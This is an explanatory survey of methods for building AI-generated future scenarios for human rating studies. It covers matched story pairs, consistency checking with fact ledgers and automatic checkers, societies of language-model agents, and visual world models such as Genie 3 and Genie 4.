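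The model can also get the law wrong. Barnett and colleagues print one pair in full, about a journalism graduate named Emily who notices that an AI's cheerful economic news doesn't match the lives of people she knows. In the rewrite, the news carries an "AI-generated" label, which Emily takes as a sign that people have reviewed it. But Article 50 waives the duty to disclose AI-written text if people have reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. A label is therefore, if anything, a sign that nobody has reviewed the text, so raters who read this pair were judging a law different from the real one.

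The rewrite changed other things too. It ended with Emily wondering which version of reality was true, although the prompt had ruled out characters reflecting on the implications. Researchers could measure the effect of rewriting alone by adding a third version, in which the model rewrites the story after reading an irrelevant law, such as a rule about food packaging. If severity also fell in that version, rewriting would explain part of the 0.38-point drop.

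A pair can be much tighter than this. Here is an invented passage from the 2075 city:

> The notice came on Tuesday. From April her father would have seven hours of care a week instead of fourteen. The system had his walking test from February, and he had walked well that day.

To make a matching version with human officials, researchers would replace "the system" with "the care office" and change nothing else. A difference in ratings would then reflect how people feel about who makes the decision, along with anything else they associate with the two names. If the model rewrote the story freely, the officials might take pity on the old man and restore his fourteen hours. The ratings would then mix people's feelings about officials with the model's prediction of how officials behave.

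The tight pair fixes the outcome, so it can't show whether officials would actually treat the father better. Researchers need other evidence for that, but they can vary the outcome between versions, as with the AI system's error rate. For the labeling law, one in ten readers might change their minds after seeing a label in one version, and five in ten in another. Researchers could use field trials to find out which is realistic.

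### Simulated cases and trend cards

Researchers can have a model act out the events and then summarize them, instead of asking it for a plot. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 38 consumer health ideas, such as estimating heart rate with a phone camera. GPT-4o turned each idea into cases that specified a user, a patient, an expected benefit, a possible harm and a way the product could fail. A model then played all the people in a case, while a "world agent" worked out the results of their actions. For example, when a simulated doctor opened an assessment screen, the world agent returned a stress score of 7.3 out of 10 and a note that the patient had seen the score and become hesitant. A final prompt condensed the record into five sentences.

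GPT-4o judged the stories against a reference set it had written in a single step. Stories that Google's Gemma model produced through simulation won 91 percent of these comparisons on average, while Gemma's single-step stories won 73 percent. Simulated stories made without the world agent also won only 73 percent, so the agent's work of deciding what happened seems to have mattered more than the conversations between characters. But the criteria included creativity and engagement, which don't necessarily make a story better for human raters to judge.

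Zhao and colleagues also tested what the stories do to people's thinking. Forty-five participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, described good and bad uses of an AI system. One group went straight to the task, another first read one hopeful and one harmful story, and the remaining group explored such stories in a discussion with simulated experts. The researchers sorted the harms that participants described into 17 types and measured their variety by Shannon entropy:

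H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of answers of each type. Entropy is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more types, and 2^H is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy.

| | No story | Stories only | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of harm mentioned | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share about health, loss of service or privacy | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Entropy (H) | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |
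| Equally common types (2^H) | 5.0 | 7.6 | 13.0 |

The differences are large, but the study was small and the groups had unequal help. The discussion group heard simulated experts talk about possible harms and had the longest sessions. The two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. The reported significance tests are also hard to trust, because a t value of −686 from 45 people probably means the analysis treated resampled copies of the data as new observations.

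If the effect is real, reading one scenario changes which harms a person has in mind when judging the next. Researchers who show raters several scenarios should therefore vary the order.

Participants can also help write the premises. *The Time Machine* (Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta et al., 2025) describes six workshops with 222 participants, mostly professionals in health and public services. Groups proposed a hypothesis about the future and chose up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards, and GPT-4 turned these into a scenario. Participants then said whether the scenario had started a debate and whether it had contributed new ideas. Depending on the workshop, 47 to 94 percent of the answers about debate and 50 to 100 percent of those about new ideas were positive.

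The 100 percent came from a session where health workers proposed specific interventions for a predicted problem. This suggests that a specific premise helps the model, although the session produced only 11 of the 198 scenarios, and the groups and topics differed between workshops. Participants also noticed that the scenarios were very optimistic about technology. The developers added a setting for the level of optimism, with mixed results. Neither of the two questions was about how good the future would be, so the answers are evidence that the scenarios were useful for discussion, but provide little evidence about whether people could rate them fairly.

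### One future in different forms

The form of a scenario can change how people rate it, even when its events are fixed. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) showed American parents two versions of the year 2050, one with strong climate action and one with little. Both drew on projections from a climate simulator. Some parents read a neutral report, some read a letter GPT-4 wrote in the voice of a stranger in 2050, and some read one in the voice of their own child as an adult.

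Compared with the report, both kinds of letter made the good future seem better and the bad one worse. They also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for the stranger's letter and 0.30 for the child's. Neither kind detectably changed support for climate policy.

The researchers had not planned these comparisons of the two futures. They also analyzed only the 1,654 parents who opened both futures; 659 of them had the report, but only 515 and 480 had the letters. Parents who gave up on a letter may have been the ones it moved least. Still, if researchers presented one premise as a letter and another as a report, they could easily mistake an effect of the form for a preference between the futures.

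A scenario can also make the rater its main character, as the As-If Machine does. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared writing such a story with reading an expert's story, in an experiment on science funding with 1,007 people and another on satellite cybersecurity with 894. Some participants in each experiment instead used the system to write about an unrelated topic. Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal one made the issue feel closer to people's own lives by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellite cybersecurity. The effect on support for the policy varied much more between the experiments, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellite cybersecurity.

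These comparisons did not use matched pairs. The expert's story about science described a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while participants wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist, so the stories differed in subject and mood as well as author.

Personal stories would also make ratings harder to interpret. Each participant writes about different events, so researchers can't average the ratings as judgments of one future. Someone who steers the story toward disaster will also end up rating a disaster. The system can get a person's life wrong too, as when it suggested a call to an aunt who had died. A fixed story about Dorota may feel more distant, but it lets twenty people judge the same week in the same city.

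## Keeping a long scenario consistent

If a story gives Dorota's father seven hours of care on page two and fourteen on page nine, its twenty raters won't all be judging the same week in her life. Some will judge a city that provides seven hours, others will judge one that provides fourteen, and some will stop taking the story seriously. Each telling therefore has to be consistent throughout and match the premise sheet and the timeline. Separate tellings can differ from one another. Dorota may win her appeal in one and lose it in the next, since researchers use several tellings partly to show that kind of variation.

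### Kinds of contradiction

A long story about the 2075 city could go wrong in at least these ways:

| Kind | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Dates and ages | Dorota is 52 in March 2075, but she remembers turning 30 in 2061, the year the council began using the system for housing. |
| Who knows what | A neighbor sympathizes about the care cut on Monday, but the notice arrives on Tuesday. |
| Physical and economic quantities | Her father has fourteen hours of care a week, but a carer spends three hours with him every day. |
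| Rules of the institutions | A clerk restores the lost hours, but only the appeals panel can change a decision. |
| Missing consequences | Four in five adults have no paid work, but the story never shows what anyone does with a weekday. |

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts contradictions into 19 types for ConStory-Bench, a benchmark that counts them in long stories written by language models. The types cover dates, knowledge, quantities and rules, as well as lapses of style such as a narrator who switches from "she" to "I". They include effects without a cause but not causes without effects. The closest types are abandoned plot elements and laws that characters break without anyone reacting.

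Missing consequences are the most serious errors in a rating study, because raters judge a premise by how it affects people's lives. A character's wrong age may annoy raters, but it won't mislead them about the city. If the story leaves out the consequences of ending paid work, they will be rating something close to present-day life with an AI system in the background.

These omissions are also the hardest errors to detect. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a formal definition of a continuity error. Let F be the set of statements that are true in a story f. A statement φ in F is an error if

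isTrue(f, F without φ) ⟹ isTrue(f, not φ)

This means that the rest of the story implies that φ is false. An extended version also counts the reader's background knowledge as evidence. Under either version, a checker needs some φ to test, and a consequence that the story omits doesn't provide one. The checker would have to infer the empty weekdays before it could detect that the story never mentions them.

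In one experiment, Ahuja and colleagues asked language models to retell fairy tales in modern settings, then had another model look for continuity errors. It flagged 14 percent of the original tales and between 27 and 53 percent of the retellings. In one kind of error, a horse talked to its owner in the modern world and nobody reacted. Writing about 2075 is a similar task, since the generator moves familiar plots into a setting where they may no longer make sense. Missing consequences are harder to spot than a talking horse because they aren't in the text. To catch them, researchers can ask whether each scene could take place today with a few names changed. If it could, they should go back to their list of consequences and find the ones that ought to have affected it.

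### Why length makes consistency harder

A story with n established facts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of facts that could contradict each other. Forty facts make 780 pairs and eighty make 3,160, so doubling the number of facts roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes the same difficulty for the writer, since characters, events and hints accumulate in proportion to length and every new passage has to fit all of them.

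Some contradictions appear only when three facts are combined. Suppose Dorota is 52 in 2075, had her daughter at 30, and remembers her daughter voting in the council election of 2061. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three would mean the daughter voted at about eight. A scenario with forty facts has 9,880 groups of three to check.

Actual errors seem to grow more slowly than these counts. Li and colleagues gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used OpenAI's o4-mini to search the results for contradictions. The number it found rose roughly in proportion to length, probably because most pairs of facts are unrelated. A tram fare can't contradict a walking test, for example. A scenario twice as long therefore probably has about twice as many contradictions, but finding them takes more than twice the work.

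The error rates ranged from 0.11 per 10,000 words for GPT-5 to 3.7 for the weakest model. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but some patterns are still useful. Errors were most common in factual details and timelines. Most models also made more errors when the prompt gave only a minimal plot than when it supplied an opening, an outline or an ending, which is another reason to write the timeline first. Models that stop early can look consistent while leaving their plots unfinished. *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, prevents this by requiring every story to reach a minimum length.

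Contradictions often appear far from the facts they contradict. The average distance between the two was 31 percent of the story's length for geography and 30 percent for dates, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. A generator that looks back only a few paragraphs would miss contradictions this far apart. Li and colleagues also measured two models' uncertainty about each next word (entropy) and found it 12 and 19 percent higher in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. Researchers who can see a model's word probabilities could use them to decide which passages to check first.

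### The fact ledger

A fact ledger is a running list of everything established in the scenario. After each scene, a person or a model adds the new facts, noting where each one comes from, when it holds and who knows it. A checker then compares later scenes with the list, so nobody has to reread the whole story each time. Grouping the facts by subject saves more work. If forty facts fall into eight subjects of five facts each, comparing them only within each subject cuts the number of pairs to check from 780 to 80, but the checker will miss contradictions between subjects.

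Here is part of an invented ledger for Dorota's week:

| Entry | Fact | Source | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the appeals panel can change a decision by the system. | Timeline | All residents |
| 2 | The panel hears a case six weeks after the resident files it. | Timeline | Anyone who has appealed |
| 3 | Dorota's father has 14 hours of care a week until March 31, and 7 from April 1. | Scene 1, Tuesday, March 5 | Dorota |
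| 4 | Dorota files an appeal. | Scene 3, Thursday, March 7 | Dorota, a clerk |

The generator then produces this line for scene 4:

> On Friday the panel gave her father back his fourteen hours.

The checker compares it with entries 2 and 4 and reports a contradiction, because the panel can't hear the case before April 18. The researchers send the generator both entries and ask it to fix only that fault:

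> On Friday the panel gave her a date, April 18. From the first of the month her father would have seven hours.

In the draft, the city corrects a bad decision overnight. In the repaired version, Dorota's father will spend seventeen days with half his care before anyone hears his case, and raters should see this consequence of the six-week wait. The researchers could also have removed the contradiction by deleting the wait from the timeline, but the city would then have treated people better than they had specified. To prevent such changes, the premise sheet should take priority over the timeline, the timeline over the scenes, and earlier scenes over later ones.

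Without the dates in entry 3, "fourteen hours" and "seven hours" would look like a contradiction. Consistent sentences often seem to conflict when they are read out of context. Ahuja and colleagues tested a program that compared a story's sentences two at a time, and it scored 0.04 on a measure where always answering "no error" scored 0.50.

Three other tools work well with a ledger:

- Retrieval finds the entries that matter for the next scene, so that the generator doesn't need the whole list. Matching words is not enough for this. A birthday dinner with Dorota's brother may depend on whether he has heard about the cut, even if the request for the scene doesn't mention care.
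- An outline graph shows each event as a point, with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers can check it before any prose exists. If the father's hours come back and no arrow leads there from a hearing, the gap is easy to see.
- A separate checking model reads each scene and the ledger in a new conversation. It should quote both of the conflicting statements, as Li and colleagues' checker does, so that a person can confirm or dismiss the report quickly.

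Wan and Chen measured how much a ledger and retrieval contribute. Their system, NSTAgent, writes one chapter at a time from an outline and a structured list with three parts: the current state of each character, past events, and promises the story has yet to keep, such as a planted clue or an expected confrontation. The prompt contains no earlier chapters, but the model can search them, reread them and correct them. The researchers compared it with a simpler method that rewrites a summary after each chapter. These are the results for stories of 20,000 words by DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

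| Version | Contradictions per 10,000 words |
|---|---|
| Full system | 8.4 |
| Without the structured list | 9.4 |
| Without searching, rereading and correcting | 9.8 |
| Rewritten summary | 10.9 |

At 100,000 words, the full system had 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words, compared with 11.8 for the summary method. With a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods were about equal at 10,000 words, but the structured list did better as the stories grew longer. A summary can lose details that seemed minor when the model wrote it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the two methods cost about the same, less than 20 cents for a 10,000-word story.

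The list of unkept promises might also help find missing consequences. Researchers could enter the consequences they drew for a telling as promises at the start, and have the checker cross each one off when a scene shows it. Any left at the end would be missing from the story. Wan and Chen did not test this use, and it would catch only consequences that somebody had already thought of.

### Three systems from 2026

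*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) describes NarraWorld, a memory system that keeps four kinds of record separate: facts about the world, each character's beliefs, unresolved developments, and possible continuations. In the paper's example, Leo leaves a key in a drawer and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. An ordinary memory stores only the new location, so the generator may send Leo straight to the book. NarraWorld also records that Leo still believes the key is in the drawer, so he looks there first. To retrieve facts for a new passage, a planning step uses a preview of the memory to identify what the passage depends on. Removing this step raised the contradiction rate on ConStory-Bench from 0.185 to 0.315 per 10,000 words.

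Human readers compared NarraWorld with two other methods on 15 stories, five per method, each at least 40,000 words long. One of the other methods simply kept the full text in the generator's context. The overall score is a weighted average:

| | Weight | NarraWorld | Full text in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 3 | 86 | 83 |
| Plot | 4 | 84 | 82 |
| World and coherence | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Style and creativity | 6 | 82 | 72 |
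| Following the prompt | 1 | 94 | 96 |
| Overall | 16 | 84.50 | 80.06 |

Style and creativity account for 3.75 points (6 × 10 / 16) of NarraWorld's 4.44-point lead. The full text scored slightly higher on coherence. In a separate set of shorter stories, readers confirmed one contradiction in each method's 12 stories. This is weak evidence that a structured memory prevents more contradictions than keeping the full text. A rater can read perhaps 3,500 words in fifteen minutes, and a scenario of that length easily fits in a current model's context. Researchers can therefore give the generator the full text and use the ledger mainly for checking.

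*From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) describes Magnet, a system that builds a story from its characters' actions. A separate agent plays each character and proposes an action, and a critic sends back actions that are implausible, repetitive or out of character. A narrator then chooses among the actions and writes a paragraph. Only the chosen actions change the shared record of the world, which helps keep rejected events out of later scenes.

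Two language models acted as editors and marked faults in five stories at each of two lengths. At 20 pages they marked an average of 84.0 faults in Magnet's stories and 208.0 in stories a single model had written. At 100 pages the averages were 86.4 and 200.7. Ho and colleagues checked a sample of these marks and agreed with 85.0 percent of one editor's and 82.5 percent of the other's. The marks included weak rhythm and unclear sentences as well as contradictions, so the counts don't measure consistency alone. The similar counts at 20 and 100 pages also don't show that faults stop accumulating, because at both lengths the editors examined the whole story, five random sections and five random sentences.

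Magnet would also need changes before researchers could use it for ratings. It replaces any goal that the characters haven't reached after 15 steps, and every 40 steps it moves the story into a new area of life, for example from a conflict at work to one in the family. These rules keep a novel lively, but they would fill Dorota's week with events that aren't on the timeline.

*Planning Beyond Text* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents PLOTTER, a system that repairs the plot before writing the prose. It draws one graph of events and another of the relationships between characters. Three critics then look for problems with theme, character and plot, and an editor adds or revises events to fix them, for up to three rounds. A program rejects any edit that creates a loop of causes or leaves an event unconnected to the beginning or the ending. Generating a script of about 10,000 words costs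 $1.68 and takes 14 minutes.

The program checks only how events connect in the graph. If a clerk restored the father's hours, that event could have a cause and lead to the ending but still break the city's rules, and the critics would have to catch it. The critics also treat a lack of suspense or turning points as a fault, and the editor can respond by adding a twist. For a rating study, researchers should probably allow only edits that fill gaps or correct existing events, because an added disaster or rescue would affect the ratings even if the story remained consistent.

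### How far to trust automatic checkers

Papers on these systems often defend their automatic scores by reporting how well the scores agree with human judgments, but the figures can look very different. For the 15 long stories in the NarraWorld test, the rank correlation between the automatic judge and the readers was 0.55. For PLOTTER, Gu and colleagues report 90.2 percent agreement between the automatic judge and professional screenwriters.

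The two figures measure different things. A rank correlation is 1 when two judges put the stories in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. If no stories tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of stories and d is the difference between a story's places in the two orders. With 15 stories, a correlation of 0.55 means that the squared differences add up to 252, so a typical story was about four places apart in the two orders.

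The 90.2 percent is how often the judge's verdict matched the majority of five screenwriters when both compared scripts in pairs. Choosing between two scripts is easier than putting 15 in order, especially when one is clearly better, and PLOTTER won some of the paper's automatic comparisons by 100 percent to zero. Luck alone doesn't explain the agreement, since Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.834. That value implies that about 41 percent of the verdicts would have matched by chance.

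The 0.55 is better than it looks beside 90.2 percent, because the readers themselves disagreed a good deal about literary quality. The judge's overall scores differed from the readers' by an average of 6.2 points out of 100, while two readers of the same story differed by 6.5.

Neither figure shows whether a checker can find contradictions. The screenwriters were choosing the better script. In the NarraWorld test, the judge scored each chapter separately and then scored the whole story from a summary, so it could easily have missed a conflict between chapters 2 and 11.

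Li and colleagues had a model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, and their checker found 550 of them. Of the 622 errors it reported, 88 percent were real. Two professional writers did much worse, finding 17.1 percent according to the paper's text and 13.9 percent according to its table. But the writers earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days, so their results are weak evidence of what a careful reader could do.

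Planted errors also make a checker's reports look more reliable than they would be on ordinary stories. The stories in that test averaged five errors each. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* also tests 36 stories without planted errors, where readers confirmed only five errors in total. The automatic checker found four of them but raised four false alarms, so half of its reports were wrong. When errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce as many false reports as true ones.

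Two readers in that test decided whether each of the 19 types of error appeared in each story. They agreed on 98.4 percent of the 684 decisions, but this figure is misleading because nearly all of the decisions were "no". In the 18 cases where at least one reader reported an error, both reported it in only seven.

Wan and Chen found that a checker also reports fewer errors per word when it is given a very long story. For an early version of their system, the reported rate fell by about 40 percent between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and it was lower still at 100,000 words. They now count only contradictions that appear in roughly the last 10,000 words, but the checker can use all the earlier text as evidence.

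Differences between studies can be far larger. NSTAgent's stories of about 10,000 words had at least 4.5 types of error per 10,000 words on ConStory-Bench, while NarraWorld's had 0.185, although both studies used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the checker. Different models wrote the stories, but much of this more than twentyfold gap probably comes from how each study ran the benchmark. Researchers should therefore compare counts only when the same checker has read every story under the same instructions.

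In a rating study, a clean report from a checker is weak evidence that a telling has no contradictions. Researchers can measure the checker by planting twenty known errors in spare tellings and counting how many it finds. They should also have a person read each telling, because people and models tend to make different mistakes. Ahuja and colleagues found that models mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction or lost track of who was still alive, whereas people mostly overlooked details. A model can therefore search for the details that people miss, with a person discarding its false alarms.

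Even a perfect consistency checker would miss some impossible scenarios, because it would compare a scenario only with itself and the documents behind it. Suppose that in the timeline, the city pays every adult's income from its own budget but collects no taxes, sells nothing and never borrows. Every scene could match the timeline without contradiction, but the city would have no way to pay anyone, and raters would be judging a life that nobody could live.

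## Simulating a future with artificial agents and explorable worlds

A simulator that tracked the city's budget would reveal the missing taxes within a few paydays, because it would keep subtracting residents' incomes from a budget with no money coming in. In a written story, the generator can state that everyone gets paid without accounting for the money. A simulation also lets researchers change one condition and compare the results. For example, they could cut the wait for an appeal from six weeks to one, restart the 2075 city from the same Monday, and see how the outcome changes for Dorota's father.

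Two kinds of simulator are useful here. In a society of language model agents, each agent plays one resident, and the simulation records what they all do. A visual world model generates what a person would see and hear while moving through the city.

### How a society of agents works

The best-known early example is Smallville, a village of 25 agents that Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) built for *Generative Agents*. Each agent began with a paragraph about its job and relationships. It also needed a memory, because a language model retains nothing from earlier calls unless it is included in the prompt.

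Every observation went into a dated list. When an agent had to act, the system gave each memory a score and put the highest-scoring ones in the prompt:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each part ran from 0 to 1. Recency fell with every simulated hour since the agent had last used the memory. The language model rated importance, and relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. Suppose Dorota's brother asks on Friday how their father is. With invented scores, two of her memories might compare like this:

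| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She had toast an hour ago | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| On Tuesday she read that her father would lose seven hours of care | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The agent would therefore talk about the care cut. When enough important memories had built up, the system prompted the model to draw general conclusions from them, such as "Dorota no longer trusts the care system", and stored those too. The model planned the agent's day in a few broad steps, then divided them into shorter and shorter activities. The agent could change its plan when it noticed something new.

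A separate program kept track of places and objects. If an agent made coffee, the program changed the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing". Users could also change an object's state. When a user set a stove to "burning", the agent who was cooking noticed, turned it off and started breakfast again.

The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the 12 invited agents came. A hundred people then ranked the agents' answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full system's answers ranked higher than those from versions without some or all of its memory, reflection and planning, and higher than those crowdworkers had written in character.

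Believable agents can still behave unlike people. Some walked into shops that had closed for the day, and many were too polite and cooperative, which the researchers blamed on the model's training. Equally polite residents of the 2075 city might accept their care cuts without appealing, so raters would see a more contented city than the premise justifies.

The program that decides outcomes matters as much as the agents. Researchers can write its rules in code, or let another language model decide what each action leads to, as Zhao and colleagues did with their world agent. Code is better for anything the premise sheet or timeline has settled, such as the six-week wait. A language model can handle small results that nobody could list in advance, such as whether a neighbor answers the door. If the model also decides who wins an appeal, the outcome will be its guess at the panel's ruling, just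 as it would be in a written story.

Researchers also have to run each version several times, because the agents' choices are partly random. Suppose Dorota's father gets his hours back by June in five of ten runs with the six-week wait, and in seven of ten with the one-week wait. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

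The most encouraging evidence concerns individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave every transcript to an agent. The agents then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They matched their own person's answers about 69 percent of the time. The people themselves, asked again two weeks later, matched their earlier answers about 81 percent of the time, so the researchers report a normalized accuracy of

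0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

A later study, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues built agents from people's answers to several hundred earlier questions, then compared the agents with those people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between an agent's answers and its person's averaged only about 0.2. Detailed personal data helped the agents predict how people differed from one another, but barely improved predictions of the average answer.

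The two figures differ more than the underlying results do. Many people give the same answer to a survey question, so an agent can often be right by choosing the common one. In the 2024 study, agents that knew only a person's demographic details already reached a normalized accuracy of 0.71. Choosing the common answer doesn't raise a correlation, which measures whether people who score higher than others have agents that also score higher. The second study also used new questions, as any simulation of a future city would have to.

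Peng and colleagues also found that the agents' answers varied less than people's. A simulated city could therefore leave out the unusual residents who would most affect its rating, such as a man who stops leaving his apartment once he has no job to go to.

A simulated society might be inaccurate even if each agent in it is accurate. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), pairs of agents repeatedly chose a name from a list and were rewarded for choosing the same one. Groups settled on a single name without any central direction. They settled on some names more often than others even when agents tested alone showed no preference between them, so testing agents individually would not have revealed this bias.

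Researchers have also compared whole simulated societies with real ones. *AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 10,000 agents through situations that included a hurricane and a universal basic income, and reports that the results agreed with real-world findings. The basic income simulation is relevant to a city where everyone receives an income, but the language model's training data may have included reports of basic income trials. The agreement could then come partly from memorized results, which would not help simulate a city that has never existed.

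*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a very simple platform where agents posted, reposted and followed one another. The platform had no algorithm designed to provoke people, but it still developed echo chambers, a small elite with most of the attention, and an advantage for extreme voices. The researchers then tested six reforms. Most helped only modestly, and showing posts in chronological order spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme content. Real platforms have the same three problems, which is some evidence for the model. But many different mechanisms could produce those problems, so the reforms might affect real users differently.

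A separate review by Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies of such simulations check only whether the agents' behavior looks believable. An agent society is therefore probably more useful to a rating study for finding possible consequences than for estimating how common they would be. If simulated residents start trading care hours with their neighbors, researchers can add that to their list of consequences, but if 12 percent of the agents do it, they shouldn't tell raters that 12 percent of real residents would.

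### From a log to something people can rate

A simulation produces a log too long for anyone to want to read. If 1,000 agents each act every ten minutes for sixteen hours a day, they take 672,000 actions in a week. Dorota alone takes 672. At ten words per action, her entries would be almost twice as long as what a rater can read in fifteen minutes.

Somebody therefore has to select, and a fixed rule is safer than asking a language model for the highlights. Researchers could keep every entry in which the program changed Dorota's home, care, money or legal position, and draw a few ordinary moments at random. Part of Dorota's log might look like this (all of it is invented):

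| Time | Action | Result from the program |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:10 | Dorota opens a notice | She learns that her father's care will fall from 14 hours a week to 7 on April 1 |
| Wednesday 15:20 | Dorota goes to choir practice | 31 people are there |
| Thursday 10:40 | Dorota files an appeal | The panel will hear it on April 18 |

The generator then turns the selected entries into prose, with instructions to add no events. A checker can compare each sentence with the log, which does the work of a fact ledger. One passage might read:

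> By Wednesday afternoon she had told nobody. Thirty-one of them were at choir, and she sang the alto line twice because the woman beside her had lost her place.

The woman beside her is not in the log. An invented detail like this is harmless if it only makes the scene easier to picture, but adding that the choir raised money for her father's care would change what happened in the city.

One resident's week doesn't show how common her experience is. Researchers could also give raters a few totals from the log, such as how many of the 1,000 agents lost care hours and how many appealed. A writer would have to invent such totals for an ordinary story. The log's totals still depend on how the simulated agents behaved, so researchers should present them to raters as part of the scenario, not as a forecast.

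It is simpler for researchers to change the rules and for raters to judge the results. Engineers do build interactive simulators to collect labels for reward models, but if raters changed the rules themselves, they would no longer all be judging the same future. The As-If Machine's personal stories have the same problem.

### How a visual world model draws the next frame

A log tells a rater what happened to Dorota, but not what her street looks like. Visual world models can supply the street. Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known examples, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe the basic procedure, in which the model creates a world frame by frame from a description and the user's actions. Suppose a rater is standing outside the appeals office:

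1. The model turns a text prompt, sometimes with a reference image, into a first frame.
2. The rater presses a key to walk forward.
3. The model takes in the recent frames, the key press and the text, and predicts what the next frame should look like.
4. The new frame appears on the screen and joins the recent frames, and the cycle starts again.

In symbols, the model draws each new frame x from a probability distribution:

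x(t+1) ~ P(x | x(t−k+1), …, x(t), a(t), c)

Here k is the number of past frames the model can use, a(t) is the user's latest action, and c is the text. If the rater types "it starts to rain", c changes and the following frames show rain. At 24 frames a second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame.

The limit on memory comes from k. If the model can use the last minute of video, k is 1,440 frames. Suppose the rater passes a mural of a heron, turns the corner and comes back after 70 seconds. The frames with the heron are no longer available, so the model generates whatever mural is likely on such a wall. A larger k would help, but the model would have to process more frames in the same 42 milliseconds.

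Progress has been quick. Genie 2, from late 2024, retained what was out of view for about 10 seconds, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025). Parker-Holder and Fruchter put Genie 3's visual memory at up to one minute.

Errors also accumulate, because the model generates each frame from earlier ones. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications* (2025) points out that a generated world has no separate reality to check a mistake against, so the model builds on the mistake. If each frame had a 1 in 2,000 chance of introducing a lasting mistake, about 49 percent of one-minute walks at 24 frames per second would be free of such mistakes (0.9995^1,440), compared with only 24 percent of two-minute walks.

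A video game avoids both problems by storing the position and state of every object, so a locked door stays locked while nobody is looking at it. However, someone has to build those objects first.

### Genie 4 and the two-minute limit

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*) and to developers a day later (Google, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*). It produces high-definition (720p) video at 24 frames a second and is the first of Google's real-time world models to generate sound, including dialogue. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* that users can type instructions to change the weather, move the camera or add people and objects.

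Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, helps to direct these events. It breaks an instruction into steps, checks the frames as they appear and adjusts the steps if the user does something unexpected. An article from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), gives the example of a kitchen fire, which should lead to smoke, then sprinklers, then people reacting. This planning makes the scene more coherent, but a language model is again determining what happens next. A rater who types "the clerk reads her appeal" will see a kind clerk or a cold one depending on which the models predict is more likely.

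Gangwar writes that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. That limit seems to be the 60-second cap that Google originally put on Genie 3 sessions in *Project Genie*, its app for exploring generated worlds, since 虎嗅网 compares Genie 4's two minutes with the trial version of Genie 3. Google had said that Genie 3 itself stayed consistent for several minutes. In *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*, Fruchter explains that the cap let Google serve more people, because every session occupies its own chip.

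In a talk at a game developers' conference, Google said that Genie 3's worlds begin to lose consistency after about a minute, according to WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes Google's guidance for developers in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026).

| Model | Duration | What it measures | Reported by |
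|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Several minutes | How long a world stays largely consistent | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Up to 1 minute | How far back visual memory reaches | Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3, conference talk | About 1 minute | When consistency begins to fail | WN Hub |
| Genie 3 in the app, at first | 60 seconds | Longest session | Google |
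| Genie 3 in the app, from November 2026 | 3 minutes | Longest session | 凤凰网 |
| Genie 4, October 2026 | Up to 2 minutes | How long a scene stays consistent | Gangwar |
| Genie 4 for developers, November 2026 | 120 seconds | Longest session | 凤凰网 |
| Genie 4 for developers, November 2026 | First 45 to 90 seconds | When coherence is best | 凤凰网 |

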